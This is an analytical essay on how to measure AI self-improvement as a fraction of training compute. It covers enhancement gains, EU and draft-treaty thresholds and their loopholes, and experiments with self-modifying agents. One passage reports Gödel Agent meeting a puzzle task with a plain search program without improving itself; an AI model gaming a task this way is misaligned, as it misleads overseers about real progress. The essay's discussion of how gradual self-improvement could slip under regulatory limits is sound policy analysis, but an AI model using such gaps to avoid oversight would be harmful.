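| Data cleaning (data) | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |

Epoch AI's article of the same title reports that some enhancements bring gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. It puts the typical range at 5 to 30. Even the low end easily passes the training-only test, since a G of 5 would justify using up to four times the original training compute on the enhancement.

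The very large values deserve less trust. For data cleaning, a fitted curve gave a G of 1,700 on one maths benchmark, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the curve does not describe how scores grow.

Toolformer shows how much G can depend on the task. Timo Schick and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10^19 FLOP. Training the base model had taken 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With its tools, the model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on benchmarks for factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. On question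 answering, it beat a model with 7 times its training compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement. The same step therefore passes the test on four kinds of task but fails on translation, where it would fail however little compute it used. These comparisons are rough because Toolformer and the larger models came from different model families.

Verification, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, greatly improves a model's accuracy but uses much more compute per answer. They had a model generate 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. At about 200 tokens per solution, the verifier was trained on 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used to train the original model. For each new problem, the original model generated 100 solutions, and the answer was the one the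 verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with verification beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer directly.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train. Since both models had trained on the same number of tokens, it also needs about 26 times as much compute per token to run. But generating and rating 100 solutions multiplies the small model's running compute by about 200, to nearly eight times that of the large one. By the break-even formula, verification uses less compute overall only for the first 670 million problems or so.

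### What later estimates found

Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, when they checked it against a later set of models. The original estimate of G, over 9, came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. With the later models, G was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The estimate for the eighth was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. If chain of thought has a G of 1.5 and uses ten times the inference compute, extending the training run by half would take less compute once the model's inference without chain of thought passed about 6% of its training compute.

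In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. G was about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, which would put f under 0.2.

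These models also generate far more text. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking increased output by 10 to 20 times. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the training and the longer thinking, which implies a factor of roughly 3 for each. The training alone would pass the test, since a G of 3 allows an f of up to 2. The training and longer thinking together use more compute per answer. At 15 times the output, they take less total compute than a new run with ten times the training compute only until inference compute, counted at the old answer length, reaches about 80% of the original training compute.

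The range of 1 to 100 reflects how uncertain these estimates are. Epoch AI had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and its curve leaves out other improvements made over the same period. But the gains were broader than those of many earlier enhancements. Only about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had paired scores showed essentially no improvement.

Estimates of the overall pace of post-training progress have much weaker support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training techniques add a threefold efficiency gain each year, and it notes that nearly all the enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for the figure.

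Epoch AI also warns about distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but this apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it does not by itself take a developer beyond its best model, because a self-improving system at the frontier has no stronger teacher to learn from. Davidson and colleagues include one case of distillation, Orca, which learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they note that the technique cannot improve the largest existing models.

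### Whether a single number can measure the gain

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the survey in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* to estimate how much a model might improve in the years after its release. They were working on risk assessments for SaferAI, a group concerned with models whose weights become public or get stolen. They defined a post-training enhancement as one that takes at most 10% of the original training compute and increases inference compute by a factor of at most 100. They call these limits very arbitrary, and their table includes two methods that exceed the inference limit, verification at 200 times the compute and the LATS agent at about 160 times.

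Lifland and colleagues came to doubt G as a measure. A high value may mean only that extra training does little for a particular skill. On a benchmark where larger models do worse, G could be infinite. Some abilities also have no sensible equivalent in compute. They doubt, for example, that any amount of training compute would let GPT-6 without internet access beat GPT-4 with it at tasks that require acting on the internet.

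Most gains are also measured on particular benchmarks, while a forecast needs an overall figure. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate G for an "average task", which they admit is not well defined. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can browse the web, they started with a gain of 20 on question answering. They judged that it would help with about two-fifths of the kinds of task that mattered, so they lowered the estimate to 8. The problem is worse if researchers mainly publish results for the benchmarks where their techniques do best.

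Nobody knows how the gains combine, either. Two techniques that each have a G of 10 might together give a gain of 100, or barely more than 10 if they fix the same weakness. To combine gains, Lifland and colleagues ranked the five kinds of enhancement by size, counted the largest gain in full, and raised each of the others to a progressively smaller power. Their preferred setting of 0.6 turns two gains of 10 into about 40. It gives a combined gain of about 46,000 for the final totals of the five kinds in their table. The lowest and highest settings they consider defensible give about 1,200 and 2.4 million.

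The little evidence they had did not settle whether gains multiply when techniques are combined. On one question-answering benchmark, they estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. They estimated about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product of the separate gains, although they had expected the techniques to overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques generally brings diminishing returns. Both groups call for experiments that apply several techniques to the same model.

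The case for G is that gains measured in other ways can't be compared. Davidson and colleagues ask how a 10% gain in accuracy on a maths benchmark compares with the same gain on a knowledge test, or with a 10% improvement in predicting text. Percentage points don't allow that comparison, and they can't be compared with the FLOP a step uses. Davidson and colleagues also argue that many estimates can be informative together, even if each is unreliable alone.

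Lifland and colleagues recommend that future work focus mostly on raw performance, but they still see some value in G for very local changes. A single self-improvement step is usually such a change, because the improved model is close to models the developer has already trained. G is therefore reasonable for judging one step on a named set of tasks. It is much less reliable for adding up a long series of steps, where errors about how gains combine can grow to a factor of a thousand.

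### Techniques that people found

Human researchers developed all the enhancements in the survey. The results show that large gains were available for little compute in 2023, at least on particular benchmarks, but not that an AI system could have found them. The survey's cost estimates mainly cover the compute used to fine-tune a model with a finished technique. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate human labour or other development costs, and published papers rarely record every failed idea.

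Compute figures can leave out a lot of human work. One technique in the survey improves verification by training the verifier on people's judgements of each reasoning step. It required a one-time use of compute equal to about 0.001% of training compute, but the researchers also needed 800,000 labels. At five seconds per label, the labelling alone would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

The self-generated puzzles come closest to self-improvement. The model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The improved model then generated more puzzles. The model produced its own training data, but people designed the loop and chose a field in which a program can check the answers.

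An AI system that had to find such a technique itself would also need compute for the search. In the previous section's hypothetical step, proposing and testing 1,000 ideas took about 1.2% of the reference model's pre-training compute. If the system needed a hundred searches of that size to find one enhancement with a general G of 5, it would use about 120%, well within the 400% that such a gain would justify. Compute for the search would then be less of an obstacle than the system's ability to think of the enhancement.

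## Fractions of training compute as thresholds

A limit on f cannot show whether a step is worthwhile, because it leaves out the gain. Forecasters and regulators still have reasons to express a threshold as a fraction of training compute. Such a threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, rules out training the model again, may keep experiments affordable, and is easy to check for anyone who knows the reference model's training compute. These are reasons to use a fraction, but they are much weaker support for any particular value.

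### Keeping pace with the frontier

A fixed compute limit goes out of date as training runs grow. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would have been about a third of GPT-3's training compute in 2020. It is 0.02% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5.

For a run of that size, 3% is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and 0.1% is 5 × 10^23. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act presumes a model to be among the most advanced, and to pose systemic risk (large-scale harm, for example to public health or security), if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A self-improvement demonstration could stay within the 3% limit and still use more compute than the training of some models that the EU supervises most closely. At 0.1%, it would use a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

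A limit that grows with the largest training runs makes sense if self-improvement steps also need more compute as models get larger, but many may not. If an AI system finds a better training method through trials on small models, those trials take the same compute whether the largest model used 10^26 FLOP or 10^27. As the largest runs grow, the step's share of training compute falls even without any progress in self-improvement. Suppose a step takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3% of the largest run. If the largest runs grow fivefold in a year, to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same step falls to 0.6%, and after another such year to 0.12%. Someone who tracked only this percentage would wrongly conclude that self-improvement took 25 times less compute than before.

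To avoid this mistake, a forecaster can separate the two causes:

change in f = change in the step's compute ÷ change in the reference model's compute

If the step's compute halves while the reference model's grows fivefold, the fraction f falls tenfold, but only a factor of two comes from the step needing less compute. Helm-Burger avoided this problem by naming GPT-5 as the reference model, since its training compute stays the same even though outsiders don't know it. But 3% of GPT-5's compute will seem smaller every year. A fixed reference model is better for comparing steps over time, and the current frontier model is better for judging how easily a leading developer could take a step today.

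The EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP has not been adjusted and is now only 2% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the figure dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the limit, which it has the power to do, but it had not committed to a change.

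### Ruling out ordinary retraining

Without a compute limit, a developer could let an AI system train a larger model in the usual way and call the result self-improvement. Any limit well below 100% prevents this, so this is as good a reason for a 50% limit as for a 3% limit.

Even under a strict compute limit, some ordinary training qualifies as self-improvement. If the limit is 3% of training compute, a developer can meet it by continuing the old training run with 3% more data, although the AI system has discovered nothing. The limit also excludes some real discoveries, such as a new architecture, if the compute count includes the training run that applies them. The amount of compute also doesn't show whether the AI system or a person found the change.

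### Who could afford a step

At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $1.1 billion. On the same assumptions, steps at various fractions of that run would cost:

| Share of the run | FLOP | H100s needed for 30 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7 × 10^26 | 260,000 | $370 million |
| 10% | 5 × 10^25 | 78,000 | $110 million |
| 3% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 23,000 | $34 million |
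| 0.6% | 3 × 10^24 | 4,700 | $6.7 million |
| 0.1% | 5 × 10^23 | 780 | $1.1 million |

Only the richest developers could pay for a step that used a third of training compute. It would have cost about 7% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and more than the R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A step at 3% would cost under 1% of OpenAI's spending but about a quarter of MiniMax's. It would cost twice as much as all the chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, including experiments, at the same rental price. A small company or a well-funded university group could afford a step at 0.1%. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than large training runs, so the real costs would probably be higher.

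With a reference run this large, a demonstration can meet a 3% limit and still cost more than most outsiders can afford. But GPT-5 may have used much less compute. If it used 10^25 FLOP, the low end of the range given earlier, 3% of its training compute would cost about $700,000. For DeepSeek-V3, 3% would cost about $220,000. The choice of reference model changes the price of a 3% step by a factor of 150, while lowering the limit from 3% to 0.1% changes it by a factor of 30.

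Outsiders also can't change the weights of a closed model except through any fine-tuning service the developer offers, so a university with a million dollars would have to improve an open model or build a scaffold around a closed one. A cheap demonstration is therefore more likely to become public if it uses an open model than if it uses the model Helm-Burger named.

### Who can check the ratio

Checking a ratio requires knowing both numbers, and a regulator is better placed to do this than a trader on Manifold. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and give its estimate of training compute to two significant figures. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers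 submit their documents through a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could therefore know a closed model's training compute, the ratio's denominator, when the public can only guess it.

The Commission accepts compute estimates from developers with an error of up to 30%, partly because developers have to make some of them before training ends. If the estimates for the step and the original training run are off by that much in opposite directions, a reported ratio of 3% could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.6%, and a reported ratio of one-third could be anywhere from 18% to 62%. Small differences from a threshold therefore mean little unless the developer publishes its records.

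### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU uses a fraction of training compute to help decide who must comply with parts of the AI Act. The Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must supply technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

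Many companies modify models that someone else developed. Under its guidelines, the European Commission considers such a company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

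The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models equally. A modification usually means training on additional data, and the same data takes more compute on a model with more parameters. For a dense model with N parameters that trained on D tokens, a modification with d more tokens gives:

f = (6 × N × d) ÷ (6 × N × D) = d ÷ D

The number of parameters cancels out, so a company becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The rule treats models of different sizes equally only if they were trained on the same amount of data, which is often not the case. The Commission's own examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion. A company could train the smaller model on 12 trillion more tokens but the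 larger one on only 6 trillion more before reaching the threshold.

The Commission gives much less support for one third. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but cites no measurements to show that one using a tenth of the training compute would not. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that a smaller modification often would, at least on particular tasks, since some techniques brought gains equivalent to at least five times more training compute for less than 1% of the training cost. The number makes more sense as a way to limit the burden on small companies. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission calls one third a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

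Some modifications are large enough to pass the Commission's threshold. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into training on top of Kimi K2.5, which implies that the modification used more than five times as much compute as training the original model. If the Commission's way of counting gives a similar result, this modification passes easily.

When a company modifying a model doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a fixed amount. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. If the original model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the fixed amount for models with systemic risk is 0.7% of its training compute. The company then becomes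 a provider after spending about $7.5 million, instead of the $370 million that a third of the actual training compute would cost, so secrecy about the original model's compute makes the threshold about 50 times lower.

For self-improvement, the biggest gap in the one-third rule is that it applies only to those who modify another provider's model. If the original provider develops its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the provider uses. OpenAI could therefore use an AI system to improve GPT-5 without ever triggering the rule. It would still have to assess the improved model's risks, because that duty continues throughout a model's life.

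For models with systemic risk, the Commission says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that they later discard. They can leave out experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans", but the Commission does not explain whether they can also leave out experiments whose lessons go to an AI system. This makes little difference for the hypothetical step described earlier, since f stays below 4% either way. But if a system needed a hundred searches to find one improvement, the searches could use more compute than the original training run. Counting them would put the modification far above the one-third threshold, while leaving them out could keep it below 3%.

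### Separate caps in a draft treaty

A treaty could ban large modifications to models altogether, whereas the EU rule assigns responsibility for the modified model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, with separate caps for training and post-training, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI systems much smarter than humans until someone can make them safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of such an agreement.

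The draft has three thresholds:

- Countries would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- They would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of that amount. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only techniques on an approved list.

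A lower cap for post-training is sensible because further training starts from everything the model has already learnt. The cap is the same for every model, so relative to training compute it is strictest for the largest ones. It is 2.5% of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 0.02% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's rule instead permits larger modifications to larger models. That suits a rule about legal responsibility, but would be dangerous in a treaty meant to stop the best models from improving.

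The final stage of the hypothetical step, training on a trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is six times the post-training cap, although it is only 2% of the reference model's pre-training compute. Only part of the search beforehand would need approval. Each of the 20 larger trials takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the approval threshold, but each of the 1,000 small trials takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below it.

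In addition to the caps, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI algorithms and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the main training cap, but only 73 days to reach the post-training cap, or about ten months at 25% utilisation. Monitoring large clusters therefore protects the main cap much better than the post-training cap.

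The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so neither cap covers improvements that leave the parameters unchanged, such as those a system makes to its own prompts, tools and memory. Helm-Burger's question, by contrast, explicitly includes such improvements.

Fixed caps also get weaker over time. Scher and colleagues note that the same amount of training compute produces more capable models as algorithms and data improve, so their proposal lets a technical body change the numbers. In an emergency, a change can stay in force for up to thirty days without political approval. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published by If Anyone Builds It, calls its numbers best guesses that need further study.

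With the 10% used by Lifland and colleagues to define a post-training enhancement, there are four relative thresholds, and each answers a different question:

| Threshold | What it compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Helm-Burger, 3% | A whole demonstration with GPT-5's training compute | Can an AI system show self-improvement cheaply? |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10% | One enhancement with the original training compute | Is this an improvement to an existing model? |
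| European Commission, one third | One outside modification with the original training compute | Who is responsible for the modified model? |
| Scher and colleagues, one tenth | The cap on post-training with the cap on all training | How much further may anyone train an existing model? |

None of the last three was designed to detect self-improvement, so they aren't evidence that 3% is too low or too high.

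### Thresholds on pace, autonomy and efficiency

AI developers have defined self-improvement by its effect on research. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, dated 15 April 2025, had two levels for self-improvement. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes both. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Evidence of this could be an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks instead of about twenty.

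Anthropic has used a lower bar for pace, a sustained doubling of the rate of progress.

Thresholds on pace can detect self-improvement that uses a great deal of compute. If a system produced a new generation every four weeks, and each took as much compute as the original training run, it would reach OpenAI's Critical level even though each generation used more than thirty times as much compute as a 3% limit allows. Helm-Burger later estimated 50% to 100% per generation, which is close to this case. Thresholds on pace also capture contributions that can't be isolated as a step. For example, thousands of AI assistants might each save researchers a little time, without any single experiment whose FLOP could be counted.

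The pace of progress is hard to attribute to an AI system because it has many causes. A company that buys more chips or hires more people also progresses faster, so it has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without the AI system. Pace also gives a late signal, because it can be measured only after several months of rapid progress. A compute fraction avoids both problems. Researchers can calculate it for a single controlled experiment, and a demonstration at 0.1% of training compute could appear long before a laboratory's overall pace changes.

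Other forecasting questions set criteria for autonomy. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires three consecutive rounds in which a system changes its own training, architecture or way of producing answers, with no human help between rounds. Each round must raise performance on a standard benchmark by at least 5%. The system must identify the kind of change itself rather than choose from a list that people wrote. That requirement excludes cases that a compute limit would accept, such as the self-generated coding puzzles, where people designed the loop.

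In the earlier comparison of maths scores, 200 times more training compute added 20 points. At that rate, a relative gain of 5% from a score of 52% is worth about a doubling of training compute, and three such gains are worth about nine times the original compute. If 5% means percentage points, three gains are worth about 50 times. But the question sets no limit on compute, so a system could use ten full training runs to achieve the ninefold gain and still qualify. Unlike Helm-Burger, the question also doesn't require later rounds to be better at producing further improvements.

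Manifold's question *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* covers efficiency over a longer period. It requires software to become at least 100 times more efficient within five years, with AI systems doing most of the research work by the later part of that period. This is a gain of only about 2.5-fold per year. If Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training techniques add a threefold gain each year is correct, those techniques alone would give a 243-fold gain in five years. The condition on research work is therefore more important for deciding whether AI systems caused the progress. The question covers long-run progress, which a demonstration that uses little compute cannot, but nobody can resolve it YES until years of evidence are available.

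The differences are easiest to see in three hypothetical cases:

| Case | 3% limit | OpenAI's Critical level | Doubled pace | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system improves small models several times, each time more effectively, for 0.1% of training compute | Yes | No | No | Only with three gains of 5% and no human help |
| A system produces a new generation every four weeks for six months, using a full training run each time | No | Yes | Yes | Only if no human helps |
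| AI assistants double the pace of a laboratory's human researchers | No | No | Yes | No |

The 3% limit and the Critical level give different results in the first two cases. A forecaster who substitutes one for the other would miss either the early evidence or the most important process.

### Many small modifications

A threshold for single modifications can miss a large change made in small steps. If a company modifies another developer's model 20 times and uses 2% of the original training compute each time, the total is 40%, but no single modification comes near the threshold of a third. The European Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification" and does not explain whether a company should add successive modifications together. It is much clearer about the limit of 10^25 FLOP, for which providers have to track cumulative compute throughout the model's life and notify the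 Commission if the total passes the limit.

Self-improvement is especially likely to happen in many small steps, since Helm-Burger expected each to use less than 0.1% of the original training compute. It would take more than 333 such steps to pass the one-third threshold. Adding the steps together would close the most obvious loophole, especially if the total included modifications by successive companies. Otherwise one company could use 20% of the original compute to modify a model and another could then use 20% more, without either crossing the threshold.

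An important change could stay below the threshold even if the compute for every step were counted. Suppose each of 20 steps uses 1% of training compute and has a G of 1.2. If the gains multiply, the final model performs like one trained with 38 times as much compute, but the steps together use only 20% of training compute, well below a third. The gains may overlap and come to much less, but the FLOP total would be the same either way.

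A regulator could instead measure how the model changed. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, an external study for the EU, discusses comparing a modified model's abilities or individual answers with the original's, and treats compute and data as indirect indicators. For a long series of small steps, the regulator would have to compare each version with the original model, because each might differ from the one before by less than a benchmark can detect, even if the last was far more capable than the first.

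## What self-improvement steps have cost so far

Most of the thresholds above rest on guesses about how much compute a step will take. Researchers have published enough experiments since 2024 to check those guesses, although few were designed to measure a step's compute as a fraction of training compute. The amount depends mainly on what the system changes. Changing the scaffold takes only inference, changing the weights takes further training, and changing the training process takes trial runs and helps only when someone trains the next model.

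### Letting a model rewrite its scaffold

When a model improves its own scaffold, the model's size drops out of the cost ratio. Processing t tokens takes about 2 × N × t FLOP and training on D tokens took 6 × N × D, so:

f = t ÷ (3 × D)

For a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 was, a scaffold step would have to process about 1.3 trillion tokens to reach 3% of training compute. Attention over long transcripts adds some compute, but published experiments are so far below 3% that the addition hardly matters.

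One early case is Meta Agent Search, from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024). GPT-4o designed agents as short Python programs, which then called a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, to answer questions. The search began with an archive of agents that people had designed. In each round, GPT-4o read the archive, proposed a new agent, reviewed its own code twice and had up to five attempts at fixing any errors. The new agent then joined the archive with its score on a set of test questions.

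A run on questions about reading, maths, general knowledge and science cost about $300 in fees to OpenAI, and a run on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, cost about $500. Most of the money was spent on testing the new agents rather than designing them.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *Gödel Agent*, which can read and rewrite its own code while it runs, including the part that decides how to improve. It starts with chain of thought and has up to 30 iterations to find something better. The usual figure for its cost is about $15. Yin and colleagues claim that it needs fewer iterations and costs less than Meta Agent Search.

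Both systems improved on the agents that people had designed:

| Questions | Chain of thought | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Maths in several languages | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| General knowledge | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

The gains in maths and reading are large, but in science the lead over the best hand-designed agent is about the size of the margin of error. The gains also transferred unevenly. The best maths agent from Meta Agent Search scored 69.5% on a second maths test, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent, but only 28.6% on the science questions.

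Gödel Agent did far better without restrictions, scoring 90.6% in maths, but mainly because it started using stronger models such as GPT-4o. A system at the frontier has no stronger model to use, either for help or for distillation. In another test, Gödel Agent had to combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it wrote an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle but made the language model no better at anything else.

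The process was also erratic. In 100 trials on the maths questions, performance fell temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. Counting failed trials, each success costs about 16% more than a single trial, which is still very little.

GPT-3.5's training compute is unknown, but training GPT-4o would have cost about $22 million at the low end of Epoch AI's compute range, given the chip price and utilisation assumed earlier. A $300 search is about 0.001% of that. Helm-Burger expected self-improvement steps to take less than 0.1% of training compute, and even a hundred such searches would come to about 0.1%.

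### How many questions it takes to repay a search

A search for a better agent can use very little compute compared with training and still waste money. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) calculated how many questions a designed agent has to answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below that of the best agent in the starting archive.

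Suppose the search costs K, the old agent costs c₁ per question and gets a share a₁ right, and the new agent costs c₂ and gets a₂ right. The costs per correct answer are equal after n questions, where:

n = K ÷ (c₁ × a₂ ÷ a₁ − c₂)

If the new agent's cost per question rises by a larger factor than its accuracy, the denominator of this fraction is negative and the search never breaks even. El and colleagues found that designed agents generally cost more to run than those in the starting archive. The search broke even after about 15,000 questions on reading and on general knowledge. Accuracy on general knowledge rose from 62.8% to 67.8%, so the new agent must have cost less than 8% more per question. The search never broke even on maths or science. Accuracy on maths rose from 38.4% to 51.8%, so the new agent must have cost at least a third more per question.

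Cost per correct answer is a reasonable measure when it is easy to check answers and try again, but it understates the value of an agent that solves problems its predecessor could never solve.

El and colleagues also tested whether the search learns from its earlier designs. They compared three versions, which differed in what the designing model could see:

| What the designing model saw | Average score of the best agent |
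|---|---|
| No search, only the starting archive | 49.0% |
| All earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search | 52.2% |
| Only the seven starting agents | 55.9% |
| The seven best agents so far | 55.2% |

The model designed better agents when given none of its earlier designs than when given all of them. Giving it only the best ones removed this disadvantage but was not clearly better than giving it none. The scores are averages over three runs, and some varied by several points between runs, so the small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The designed agents also tended to solve the same questions, which limits what a developer could gain by combining them.

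Self-improvement may not need a long loop. In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a model review its wrong answers once, group them by topic and question type, and write advice on each group for its own prompt. With a majority vote among five answers, this method scored 74.3% in maths, compared with 64.2% for Gödel Agent, and it also did better than Gödel Agent on reading and general knowledge.

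But Hou and colleagues took Gödel Agent's scores from the earlier work and ran only their own method. In their tests, the majority vote scored 63.5% in maths without any advice, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported 28.2% for the same technique, also with GPT-3.5. The advice added about 11 points, much less than the 35-point difference between the two set-ups. Comparisons between self-improvement methods in different papers are therefore unreliable unless the starting scores match.

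### Updates that cost more than the work

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the cost of self-improvement while an agent is in use. They gave agents 105 software tasks from seven code repositories and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. After each task, the agent received a score and could use the experience to update its scaffold for later tasks.

The "RSI Tax" is the number of tokens that go into these updates, including ones the agent ends up rejecting. Zhang and colleagues divide it by the tokens the agent uses to carry out the tasks. They tested six methods, each with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna:

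| Method | What it updates | Average accuracy | Update tokens, relative to task tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | None |
| ReasoningBank | A memory of useful strategies | 53.6% | 5% to 7% |
| Meta-Harness | The code that controls the agent | 57.1% | 109% to 329% |
| EvoSkill | A collection of skill files | 55.4% | 144% to 393% |
| RRSI | The control code, avoiding edits that only suit one benchmark | 54.9% | 126% to 347% |
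| Simple Reflection with Notes | One short note | 59.2% | 0.04% to 0.4% |

Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI all search for improvements by generating candidates and testing them. With all three, the agent used more tokens improving itself than doing its tasks, for every combination of model and task set. Testing took 75% of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness, 78% for EvoSkill and 94% for RRSI, because testing a candidate means running the agent on whole tasks again. In the most extreme case, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test skill collections it already had, while the 89 terminal tasks took 182 million.

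After one task, Meta-Harness used about 600,000 tokens to test new control code that could not have replaced the current version, which had already scored 100%, because the rule required a higher score. In the four more complex methods, between 24% and 64% of the update tokens went into changes that no later task used.

In Simple Reflection with Notes, the model reads excerpts from its failures after every four tasks and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it sees during later tasks. The method does no verification. It had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. It used 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total than the three search methods and about 4% more than an agent that never learned.

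There is fairly strong evidence that the note is as good as the searches, but only weak evidence that it is better. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek's model, it beat Meta-Harness by 78.7% to 77.5%, a difference of one task out of 89. Zhang and colleagues ran the terminal tasks in only one order and did not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary. They also adapted the methods. For example, EvoSkill was originally tested on a fixed set of tasks, and much of its re-testing happened because they kept changing the set. About 98% of the update tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, including text that a provider can store and reuse with little compute, so the updates' share of actual compute may be lower than their share of tokens.

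The 393% figure for updates is relative to the compute for carrying out tasks, not for training the model, so it does not refute a 3% limit. The most EvoSkill used for updates was 716 million tokens. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as V3 did, that is about 0.002% of its training compute.

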